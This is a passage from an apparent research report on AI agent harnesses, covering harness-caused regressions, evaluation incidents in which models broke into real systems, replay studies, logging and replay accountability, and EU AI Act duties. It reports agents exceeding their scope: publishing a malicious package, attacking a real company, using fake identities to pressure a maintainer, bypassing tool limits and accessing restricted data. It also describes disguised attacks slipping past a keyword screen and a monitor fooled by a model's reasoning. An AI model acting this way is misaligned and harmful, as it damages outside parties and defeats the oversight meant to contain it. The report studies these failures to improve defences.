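To avoid needless refusals, the harness instructed the model to be more helpful whenever the keyword screen found nothing suspicious. Simple disguises cut the share of attacks that the screen caught from 38.7% to 0.4%, so nearly all of them reached the model with that instruction. On these disguised attacks, the model did more harm through its tools than it did without the harness.

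Marking outside text as data was the simplest part and worked best against instructions hidden in documents. With no other safety instructions, it stopped every such attack on all six models. However, it does not protect against harmful requests from the user, and in an earlier test, a prompt reduced to little more than this marking led to more harm on tasks with tools.

These safeguards mostly work by changing what the model reads or by consulting another model, but permission rules can block a command. The V3AST-Bench results for Claude Code and Codex don't show how well this blocking works, because Feng, Xiong and colleagues turned off permission checks in Claude Code and both approvals and the built-in sandbox in Codex. They did this so the agents could work without a person present. Stricter settings might prevent much of the harm they measured but leave more work unfinished.

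## What deployed agents and real incidents show

The experiments described so far compared different configurations on the same tasks. When an agent gets worse in daily use or attacks a stranger's computer, there is usually no second configuration to compare it with. Such an incident shows that a behavior is possible and suggests causes, but without a control nobody can tell how often the behavior happens or which cause was necessary.

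### A coding agent that declined without new weights

In spring 2026 some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- a new default for reasoning effort
- a caching change, meant to save processing, that dropped the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation
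- an edit to the system prompt, meant to make the model less wordy

The three changes affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Anthropic's kit for building agents, but not the API, through which developers call the model directly. Anthropic had fixed all three issues by 20 April.

The unaffected API is a rough control. If worse weights had caused the decline, developers who called the model directly should have noticed it too. But they had different tasks and expectations, so this comparison is much less controlled than changing the harness on a fixed benchmark.

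The caching fault also fits the ARC-AGI-3 results, where keeping the model's earlier reasoning helped a great deal. But complaints don't measure pass rates or show how much each of the three changes contributed.

### Test agents on the real internet

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. In each incident, the model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise that required it to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

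Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. The four incidents went differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages.
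- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real and assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model broke into outside systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

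The last case may involve the control loop as well as the network. Anthropic has not yet analysed that incident as closely as the others, so it is unclear how much a working exit would have helped.

AISI's incident came to light in the same week. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, and had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In Anthropic's incidents, the agents had internet access by accident, a difference noted in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

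In ten of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

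Nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, even in the same test. UK AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the challenge, and that later agents had found and reused what it left behind. The runs were therefore not independent. A faulty prompt also led the agent in some runs to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

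### What internet access explains

The chance that an agent attacks a real target is the product of two probabilities:

`P(real target attacked) = P(agent attempts it) × P(attempt gets out | agent attempts it)`

The first factor is the agent's tendency to act, and the second is its reach. An agent in a fully isolated environment has zero reach, so the product is zero for any model. Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented its incidents, and that causal claim hardly needs a controlled comparison to support it.

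Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, finds it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and their classifiers were disabled. The counts don't fully support him, since Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34 of its 35, all with the same access. Internet access made the attacks possible, but something else determined which agents attempted them. AISI had not expected agents to use their access against real people and had given them no instruction against it.

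The two factors can also affect each other. An agent that finds a way out reads different text from one that finds every route closed, so it may form a different plan. The formula lets an investigator examine each factor separately, but changing the agent's access can change both.

### Replays that changed what the model read

Investigators can get closer to a controlled experiment by replaying an incident. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, change some of the text and let the model continue from there many times with simulated tools.

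The internal research model, for example, stopped its attack once it decided that its target was real. This may have been luck rather than good judgment, because the model continued attacking in most runs when Anthropic resampled from the transcript.

Closer study also changed Anthropic's account of the cause. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It also said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

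Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's most serious run as follows:

1. They took the transcript from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and shortened it to a summary, using the same context compaction as the original test.
2. They corrected the summary where it misleadingly described real people and services as simulated. For example, they changed "personas" to "people".
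3. They added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person outside the scope of the exercise.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system invented the results of its tool calls, and nothing reached the internet.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed with an explicit order not to attack, and the model continued in three of 25 runs.

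AISI finds those three runs concerning because the order was so clear. The other 22 are just as relevant to someone building a harness, because a direct prohibition stopped them after sixteen pieces of information, including a statement that the maintainer was out of scope, had not stopped any run. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would more often appear in a system prompt or a user's message, and they did not test it there.

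A harness can also contribute through compaction, as the word "personas" shows. The model had guessed that the people were invented, and compaction carried the guess into a summary that the model then read as a record of its work. Järviniemi and colleagues corrected the wording in every replay, so their results show that Mythos 5 would attack without it, but not how much it had contributed to the original attack.

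Anthropic's replays of the Python package incident suggest that context strongly affects how the same model interprets tool outputs. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 read the outputs one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had treated about 1% of the results of its actions that way.

Anthropic then added hints that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox about as often as before. But after reading one unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

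This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that 16 clarifications had no effect. The two teams used different attacks and stopped them at different stages. The position of the text may also matter, because Anthropic's line appeared in the latest tool output, while AISI's clarifications were spread through a long summary.

Another experiment supports that explanation. Anthropic inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

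| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns is a small part of a run that lasts many hours, so a rule given once at the start may have little effect by the time it is needed. This is a reason for harnesses to repeat their rules during the work. However, Anthropic's experiment placed a single reminder near the harmful action, so it does not show whether constant repetition would keep working.

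### The same scenarios with other models

Järviniemi and colleagues compared models on 100 simulated cyber challenges, each with an in-scope target and a record of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the main reason found in a model's reasoning for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
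|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
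| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The models had the same scenarios and the same kind of simulated tools, so differences in access cannot explain why their attack rates ranged from 0% to 60%. Most of that difference must come from the models or from how each one responded to this setup. Newer models are not necessarily more restrained. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did, but the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

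GPT-5.5's zero result is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models of this kind might attack more often when attacking is easier. With greater reach, GPT-5.5 could therefore show a tendency to attack that did not appear in the test.

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low. AISI ran these scenarios without context compaction, and Opus 4.8 reasons at such length that it filled its million-token context window before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

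AISI cannot tell whether the newer Claude models have lower rates because they are better aligned or because they are better at noticing an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently if it believed that its victims were real, but its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

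Anthropic tested some of the same models in its own simulated exercise, where the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. AISI's tests produced the same order but much lower rates for the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which attempted delivery in 1% of runs or fewer. The teams used different scenarios and counted different actions, so neither team's figures can be taken as a measure of a model's general tendency.

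The software and network around the model therefore entirely determine what an agent can reach. How the agent tends to act depends heavily on the model but also on its instructions, since adding an order not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in most replays.

### Safeguards that depend on the model's explanation

The tests behind all these incidents ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released products. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of its main incidents, and that the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

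A monitor that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A network rule avoids this problem because it blocks a connection whatever reason the model gives. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) therefore holds that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

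Neither organisation found attacks of this severity in ordinary use, and Anthropic considers them unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases in which Claude overstepped, with minimal effects outside the company. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed restricted data, and got round the limits of the tool it used to fetch web pages. Restricting one tool therefore may not keep an agent from a resource if the model can find another way to access it.

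## What must be recorded to say which agent acted

Anthropic and AISI could replay their incidents because they had the transcripts and knew which software had produced them. The owner of a damaged repository may know only the model's name. That name identifies the weights at most, and it doesn't identify even those if the provider has replaced them without notice.

The harness changes far more often than the model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted releases between March 2025 and February 2026 and found an average of 18 a week for OpenCode, 12.4 for Codex and 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Their counts appear to include test builds, because only 43 of the 288 Qwen Code releases they list were stable. Users may not notice an update. In one example session, Qwen Code updated itself without the user doing anything.

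Many agent updates do not change the model's input. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran 1,886 stable releases of five coding agents and intercepted the first request each sent to its model. The instructions or tool definitions changed in 29% of updates. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding others, which cut the request from about 77,600 characters to 20,400. Version 2.1.70 restored them a day later, so an incident report that mentions only "Claude Code 2.1" could refer to either version. The count would miss updates to permission checks or the control loop that did not alter the first request.

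### What counts as the same agent

Experimenters sometimes treat several releases of a harness as one. Most of Liu and Han's Claude Code runs, for example, used releases from 2.1.259 to 2.1.273. That is reasonable for measuring an average, but someone tracing an incident needs to know the exact release, because any update in such a range might be the cause.

A looser definition suits other purposes. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a method for updating robot software, gives each agent an identity hash, a short code computed from its persona, its policy files and the names of its capabilities. Changing even one character of this data almost certainly changes the hash. Upgrading the "grasp" capability doesn't change its name, so the hash stays the same and the operator's certificate stays valid. But if the robot starts dropping things after the upgrade, the operator can't tell from the hash what changed.

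Different agents can also share a configuration. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that many agents from one release may have the same model hash, and gives each agent its own cryptographic key. A record therefore needs an identifier for the particular run as well as a description of the configuration.

"The agent deviated" can mean that someone ran a configuration other than the approved one, which comparing records can show. It can also mean that the approved configuration did something its tests gave no reason to expect. That is harder to establish, because the model's replies vary even when nothing has changed.

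### A minimum record and one changed permission

A hypothetical agent repairs failing tests in a company's billing software. On Monday, it needs a person's approval to run `git push`, the command that sends code to the shared repository. On Tuesday, someone changes the rule so that the command runs without approval. This invented record shows only the first four characters of each hash.

| Field | Monday | Tuesday |
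|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | 0412 | 0413 |
| Model name, requested and reported | model-x; model-x-0901 | same |
| Weight hash | unavailable (hosted model) | same |
| Model settings | high reasoning effort; provider's default sampling | same |
| Harness | version 3.4.1; package hash 9c1e | same |
| System prompt | hash 51b7; text archived | same |
| Tool definitions | read file, edit file, run command; hash e08d | same |
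| Permissions | `git push`: ask a person; hash 77a2 | `git push`: allow; hash c3f0 |
| Context rules | 200,000-token window; summarise when 80% full | same |
| Limits | 60 turns; 2 million tokens; 30 minutes | same |
| Configuration hash, covering every field above except the run identifier | 2d94 | b61a |
| Call 14 in the log | model requests `git push`; person refuses; command does not run | model requests `git push`; rule allows it; command runs |

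The change appears in the permissions, the configuration hash and call 14. The system prompt and tool definitions match, and the model may have read exactly the same text up to call 14 on both days. (Some harnesses also describe their permissions in the prompt, so the prompt's hash would change too.) If the company had recorded only the prompt and the tools, call 14 would be the only clue, and a run in which the model never tried to push would contain none.

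Permissions are becoming more important to record. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that developers are moving rules out of the prompt, where the model reads them, and into configuration, which the software enforces.

Recording the system prompt alone would also miss most of the model's input. In the latest Claude Code release that Paixão and colleagues captured, the system prompt made up 13% of the first request and the tool definitions 77%. The description of one tool, which runs multi-agent workflows, was longer than all the instruction text. Paixão and colleagues recommend storing the whole captured input with each release.

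*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gives a fuller example of a call log. Its auditing tool, TRACE, saves the complete context before each model call, the request as sent, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory or files. It also saves the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. Comparing the two names would reveal a substitution only if the provider reported it.

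Software can compare such records automatically. *KYA* (2026) computes a hash over 18 fields, including the prompt, tools, model and access level, and lists what changed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) blocks any agent whose model, tools or prompt differ from the approved ones. But its simulation does not check the program files or the host computer, so a modified harness could pass.

### Why good answers do not identify an agent

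An agent's answers may not reveal that the agent has changed. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) altered one part of an agent at a time, such as its model, prompt or tools, in ways meant to keep its answers acceptable. A simple rule-based scorer accepted 88.6% of the altered agents' answers, and a GPT-5-nano judge accepted 94.1%. They conclude that stronger judges miss more changes. But the GPT-5-nano judge also accepted slightly more answers from the unaltered agents (99.7% against 97.6%), so some of the increase may just be leniency.

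Their mathematical result does not depend on the judge. Let ε be the average difference between two agents' output distributions on the test inputs, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With N independent samples, any test's chance of flagging the altered agent exceeds its chance of flagging the original by at most:

`N × ε`

If ε is 0.001, then 100 samples give an advantage of at most 10 points. On tasks where the model never tries to push, ε is zero for the billing agent's new permission, so no number of samples helps.

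In one experiment, Su and colleagues hid an instruction in the prompt of a Qwen2.5-7B agent. The instruction took effect only when a trigger word appeared. The altered agent made the same decisions as the original on the ordinary test, but gave harmful answers on 81% of 58 inputs that contained the trigger.

Comparing hashes caught every alteration in the main experiment, which was guaranteed because each one changed a part that the record covered. When Su and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, which their record left out, a third of the outputs changed but every hash still matched. Rewording the system prompt changed the hash but none of the agent's decisions, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm.

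### Disclosure standards

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a Harness Card with seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card lists details that the billing record covers only by giving the harness version, such as when the harness retries, how it parses replies, and what it checks before accepting an answer. The card is therefore better than the billing record for explaining why two harnesses score differently.

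The card is less useful for identifying an agent, because its minimum fields include neither a release number nor a hash, and it does not record individual calls. In the example that Zhang and colleagues filled in, the permission entry reads "Allowlist-oriented tool governance", which would stay the same if `git push` were added to the allowlist. However, the minimum fields include the allowlist rules, so a complete card would show the change.

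Vats and Golev also ask for full harness specifications, but most of their advice concerns results. They want leaderboards to rank pairs of harness and model, and to report tokens per solved task, latency, types of failure, and idle turns, in which the agent neither edits a file nor runs a new command. OpenCode averaged about two idle turns per task, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose. These numbers are useful to buyers, and a sudden jump might alert an operator that the configuration has changed. But they can't be used to identify the configuration, because different configurations can produce the same numbers. Vats and Golev also used default sampling settings, which they warn a provider can change between runs, so a record should give the actual values wherever the provider discloses them.

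Some software suppliers already publish a bill of materials, which lists a program's components. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) gives the existing formats, including two designed for AI, a score of zero for coverage of prompt hashes, tool descriptions and permissions. It proposes a format that covers all three, but rates its coverage of model details at half that of the AI formats, so an operator might need to use the new format alongside one of those.

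### One fixed harness or a grid of pairs

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways of comparing models. An evaluator can run every model in one disclosed harness, which gives a clean ranking for that harness only, or run every model in every harness, which also shows whether the ranking changes between harnesses.

The smallest grid they accept has two models and two harnesses, with the same task order, execution environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules throughout. The harnesses must differ in something likely to matter, such as how they compress context. Besides the variance split, Zhang and colleagues ask evaluators to report how often the model ranking reverses, and a measure of the model-harness interaction called partial eta squared:

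`η²_p = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error)`

Each SS is a sum of squared deviations, so the measure compares the interaction with the interaction plus unexplained variation. It tends to be too high in small grids. An evaluator who has only one overall score for each pair has no error term and cannot use the measure.

A grid, which tests every model in every harness, requires many runs. Liu and Han calculate that with 445 tasks, an evaluator would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Running ten models on that many tasks takes 4,450 attempts in one harness and 22,250 in five, before any reruns. Using a single harness is a sensible way to reduce that number if the published claim names the harness, as in "model A beats model B in mini-SWE-agent". Claiming more broadly that A is the better model for agents requires a grid. Neither design covers untested pairings,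 and GLM-5.3's high rate of harmful actions in Codex shows how far one pairing can depart from the averages, so a company should test the configuration it plans to use.

### How PeerReview proves a fault

Computer scientists faced a similar problem long before language models, in networks whose machines belong to organisations that do not trust one another. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that can prove which machine broke the rules:

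1. Each machine logs every message it sends or receives and occasionally saves a snapshot of its state. Entry k has a sequence number s_k, a type t_k, some content c_k and a hash that also depends on the previous entry's hash: `h_k = H(h_{k−1} || s_k || t_k || H(c_k))`. Here H is the hash function and || joins pieces of data. Altering an old entry therefore changes every later hash.
2. A machine attaches a signed copy of its latest hash to each message, and the recipient returns one of its own. If either later rewrites its log, the log will contradict its signature.
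3. Other machines act as witnesses. They collect the signed hashes and check that the machine keeps a single log, not a different version for each partner.
4. A witness loads a snapshot into a trusted copy of the software, called the reference implementation. It feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with those in the log.

PeerReview requires deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same state and inputs. Any mismatch then proves a fault, anyone can repeat the check, and no correct machine is ever exposed as faulty. PeerReview also needs at least one honest witness for each faulty machine to catch every observable fault.

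Replay cannot show whether an input was true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Replay also cannot detect harmful behaviour that the rules allow.

Many ordinary programs are not fully deterministic, because their behaviour depends on things like the timing of interrupts. In *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues logged those events too, so that a replay could reproduce them. Their system caught all 26 cheats they tried in the online game Counterstrike. The game's frame rate fell by 13%, and the compressed log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour.

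### Which parts of an agent's run can be replayed

A harness can record the model's replies once and supply them again during replay. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that stores each model reply under a hash of the full request, and each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. In strict mode, the replay stops at the first event that differs from the log. A demonstration with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls produced identical logs of 671 events each time. Because it used prerecorded replies, the demonstration shows that the replay works, but not whether a live agent would act the same way twice.

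In the notation introduced at the start, an investigator can check each part of a step as follows:

- **The text c(s_t) that the model receives:** exactly, by rebuilding it from the logged state.
- **The reply a_t:** only statistically, by sampling the model many times on the same text.
- **The tool result o_t:** only against outside evidence, such as the repository server's own record of a push.
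- **The permission decision and the next state s_{t+1}:** exactly, as long as ordinary code produces them.

Suppose investigators replay Tuesday's call 14 from the billing example on a reference copy of harness version 3.4.1 with Monday's permission file. The replay requires approval for the command, but Tuesday's log shows that the command ran without it. If the log is genuine, Monday's approved configuration was not in use. When they replay the call with Tuesday's file, the result matches the log. So the harness worked as configured, and the changed rule allowed the command to run without approval.

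Explaining why the model asked to push is harder. If investigators sample its reply 300 times and it never asks, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is still almost 1%. At that rate, the model would be expected to ask at least once in thousands of runs. One strange reply therefore cannot prove that the provider changed the weights, although a large shift across many replies could. The investigators also need access to the original model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

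All this assumes that nobody has altered the log. An operator who controls the only copy can rewrite it and recompute every hash. PeerReview prevents this by giving signed hashes to other parties. The model provider could hold these hashes for an agent, since it receives every request.

When a harness itself calls a model, less of it can be replayed exactly. Context compaction often involves such a call, as do some permission checks. *Harness Engineering* found that, among the agents it tracked, the number using a model to approve actions rose from one to two in three months. The log has to include these calls too.

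*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an extra audit record whenever a harness compacts its context, merges memories or returns to an earlier state. Ordinary code can check some of these records, but checking whether a summary kept an important rule requires another model call, and it is unknown how often this catches real failures. In AISI's incident, a summary had described real people as "personas", which shows why such checks matter.

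Some purposes require less detail. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a software team can explain why it accepted a change without reproducing the model's exact words. The team needs a record of the requirements, the repository's earlier state, the task settings, the tool calls and the test results. That record is not enough to estimate how likely the model was to write the change.

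### Hidden weights, secret prompts and private data

Outsiders cannot compute a hash of a hosted model's weights. The provider could sign a statement of which weights produced each reply, but users would have to trust that statement. KYA acknowledges this limit, listing changes in a hosted model's behaviour among those its hash cannot detect.

Outsiders can try to recognise a model from its behaviour. *AgentTrace* (2026) gives an agent the task of copying chosen strings exactly into a tool call, then compares its errors and repairs with profiles of known models. Su and colleagues used 40 test prompts to tell three models apart and identified the right one 76.7% of the time. Two of the models gave identical answers to 37.5% of the prompts, although one was 4.5 times as large as the other. That accuracy is too low to establish which model produced a single disputed reply, and a test run after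 an incident identifies only the model in service at the time of the test.

Vendors may also consider their prompts trade secrets. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source code, but Paixão and colleagues captured the first request from 493 of 494 releases by directing it to their own server. Text that passes through a user's computer is therefore hard to keep secret. A vendor that adds prompts on its own servers could publish a hash of the text in advance and show the text only to an auditor, who could confirm that it matches the hash.

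A harness that rewrites itself needs a new configuration hash after every edit. The log should also contain the edit, just as Nakajima's design logs changes to an agent's rules. When a harness divides work among several models, as those described by Guo and colleagues do, the log should name the model used for each call. For work passed between agents from different companies, Srinivasan proposes recording which agent acted at each handoff, along with its instructions, output and developer.

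Complete logs can contain source code, passwords and customers' personal data. PeerReview reduces what a witness receives by substituting a hash for any part of a message that the replay does not use. An agent's operator could do something similar, because checking the permission decision at call 14 requires only the requested command and the rules. But without the rest of the text, investigators could not rebuild what the model read or sample its reply again. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months or longer. An operator that deletes the full text sooner and keeps only hashes could still show which configuration ran, but not how often the model would have made the same request.

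## How current law divides duties between model makers and agent builders

A good log can show that an agent pushed code because somebody had changed a permission rule. The country and what the agent does determine whether the model maker, the harness builder or the company running the agent had a legal duty to prevent that. The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules, while in the United States much of the answer comes from general liability law.

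### The model and the system in EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and the large language models behind agents normally fall into this class. An AI system is the working product. Article 3 of the Act defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments".

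The EU AI Act has no category for agents, and according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it doesn't need one. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it also counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface, so the Act's rules for models and for systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

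An agent built on another firm's model "creates two distinct regulatory objects", according to *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). A different firm may be responsible for each.

| Role | Who this usually is | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | the firm that trains the model and offers it in the EU | document the model, inform firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
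| Provider of a model with systemic risk | the same firm, if the model is among the most capable | also assess and reduce systemic risks, and secure the model |
| System provider | the firm that puts the model in a harness and offers the agent | for high-risk uses, manage risks, document the system, allow human oversight and pass a conformity assessment |
| Deployer | the company that uses the agent in its work | for high-risk uses, follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs |

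A conformity assessment is a check that a system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Nannini and colleagues argue that whether an agent is high-risk depends more on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people it affects than on its architecture. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but they list no high-risk trigger for an ordinary coding agent. Two agents with the same weights and harness can therefore fall under very different rules.

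The EU AI Act's duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, and its transparency rules for agents that talk to people or generate content have applied since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to help firms comply.

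In the simplest case, one firm has both roles. Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, so it has duties for the model and the system. A company that sells its own harness with Claude inside would normally be the provider of that system, and Anthropic would remain the provider of the model.

A harness that ships without a model and lets users connect one is harder to classify. On its own, it infers nothing, so it may not be an AI system. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by people who work in legal compliance, suggests that bringing one's own model into a system may count as integrating it. On that reading, a company that connects a model to an open-source harness could become the provider of the resulting agent as well as its deployer.

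### When a changed model gets a new provider

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain when a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties. This happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission compares two amounts of training computing:

`C_modification / C_original > 1/3`

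For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier would cross the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. If the modifier can't determine or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first.

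A modifier who reaches the threshold must document only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk and notify the Commission.

A harness change uses no training compute, so its ratio is zero however much it adds to what the agent can do. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by more than half, with no additional training. Using the Commission's own unit, training compute, Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that on many benchmarks, asking a model to reason step by step helped as much as using more than nine times the original training compute.

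The threshold is only indicative, but the guidelines make it unlikely that a gain in capability alone, however large, would turn a harness builder into a provider. The European Commission writes in them that modifications typically involve training on more data, and its examples treat putting a model into a product as integration. The Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter and describes the one-third threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

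Endal and colleagues object that the threshold can miss modifications that take little compute but greatly change a model's behaviour. They also describe two companies that had to classify themselves under the law. One sold a platform of GPT-4 chatbots, to which it had added its own prompts and document search. It concluded that it was a downstream provider, but not the provider of a new model or of a high-risk system.

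The other company, Unique AI, offers a platform on which banks and insurers build agents. With help from a law firm, it concluded that it was a distributor, not a provider, in most of its contracts. That reading seems generous for a company that adds chains of prompts, document search and database queries to the models. Nannini and colleagues' account of the system layer suggests that such a company is a provider. In Endal and colleagues' account of the two cases, no authority had confirmed either company's view.

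A harness builder can acquire a model maker's duties without changing the model's weights. If a model maker supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use on the EU market, the Commission considers a builder who sells an agent containing that model in the EU to be the model's provider.

In law, "the same model" can also cover more than one set of weights. The Commission treats everything the original provider does after the large pre-training run, including later training, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that replaces the weights but keeps the name may therefore still be offering the same model in law, although an investigator would need to record it as a different one.

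### When a changed system counts as a new one

The rules for systems are more relevant to the harness. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which reproduces the text of the Act, defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. The definition does not depend on how much compute was used in training.

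A substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change becomes the provider. So does anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that turns a general chat system into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if its only technical change is a prompt template.

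*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, lists the kinds of change that could alter a high-risk system's risks. These include new external tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. The list is a proposal for official guidance, which the Commission was still preparing in June 2026. The next table applies the rules for models and systems to a hypothetical recruiting agent that a company buys and then changes.

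| Change | New model provider? | Substantial modification of the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 1% of the original training computing | probably not | possibly, for instance if accuracy falls for some groups |
| A new tool that searches applicants' social media | no | possibly, if it creates risks the assessment did not cover |
| Rejection letters go out without a recruiter's approval | no | probably, because it weakens human oversight |
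| The agent also decides on promotions | no | probably, because the purpose has changed |
| A newer model in the same harness | no | depends on whether the assessment foresaw it |

The first four answers in the last column assume that the original assessment did not already allow for the change. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a reason to define the first assessment broadly. A provider that updates its harness several times a week could describe and test expected updates in advance, but an assessment that anticipated every possible prompt and tool would have little specific content.

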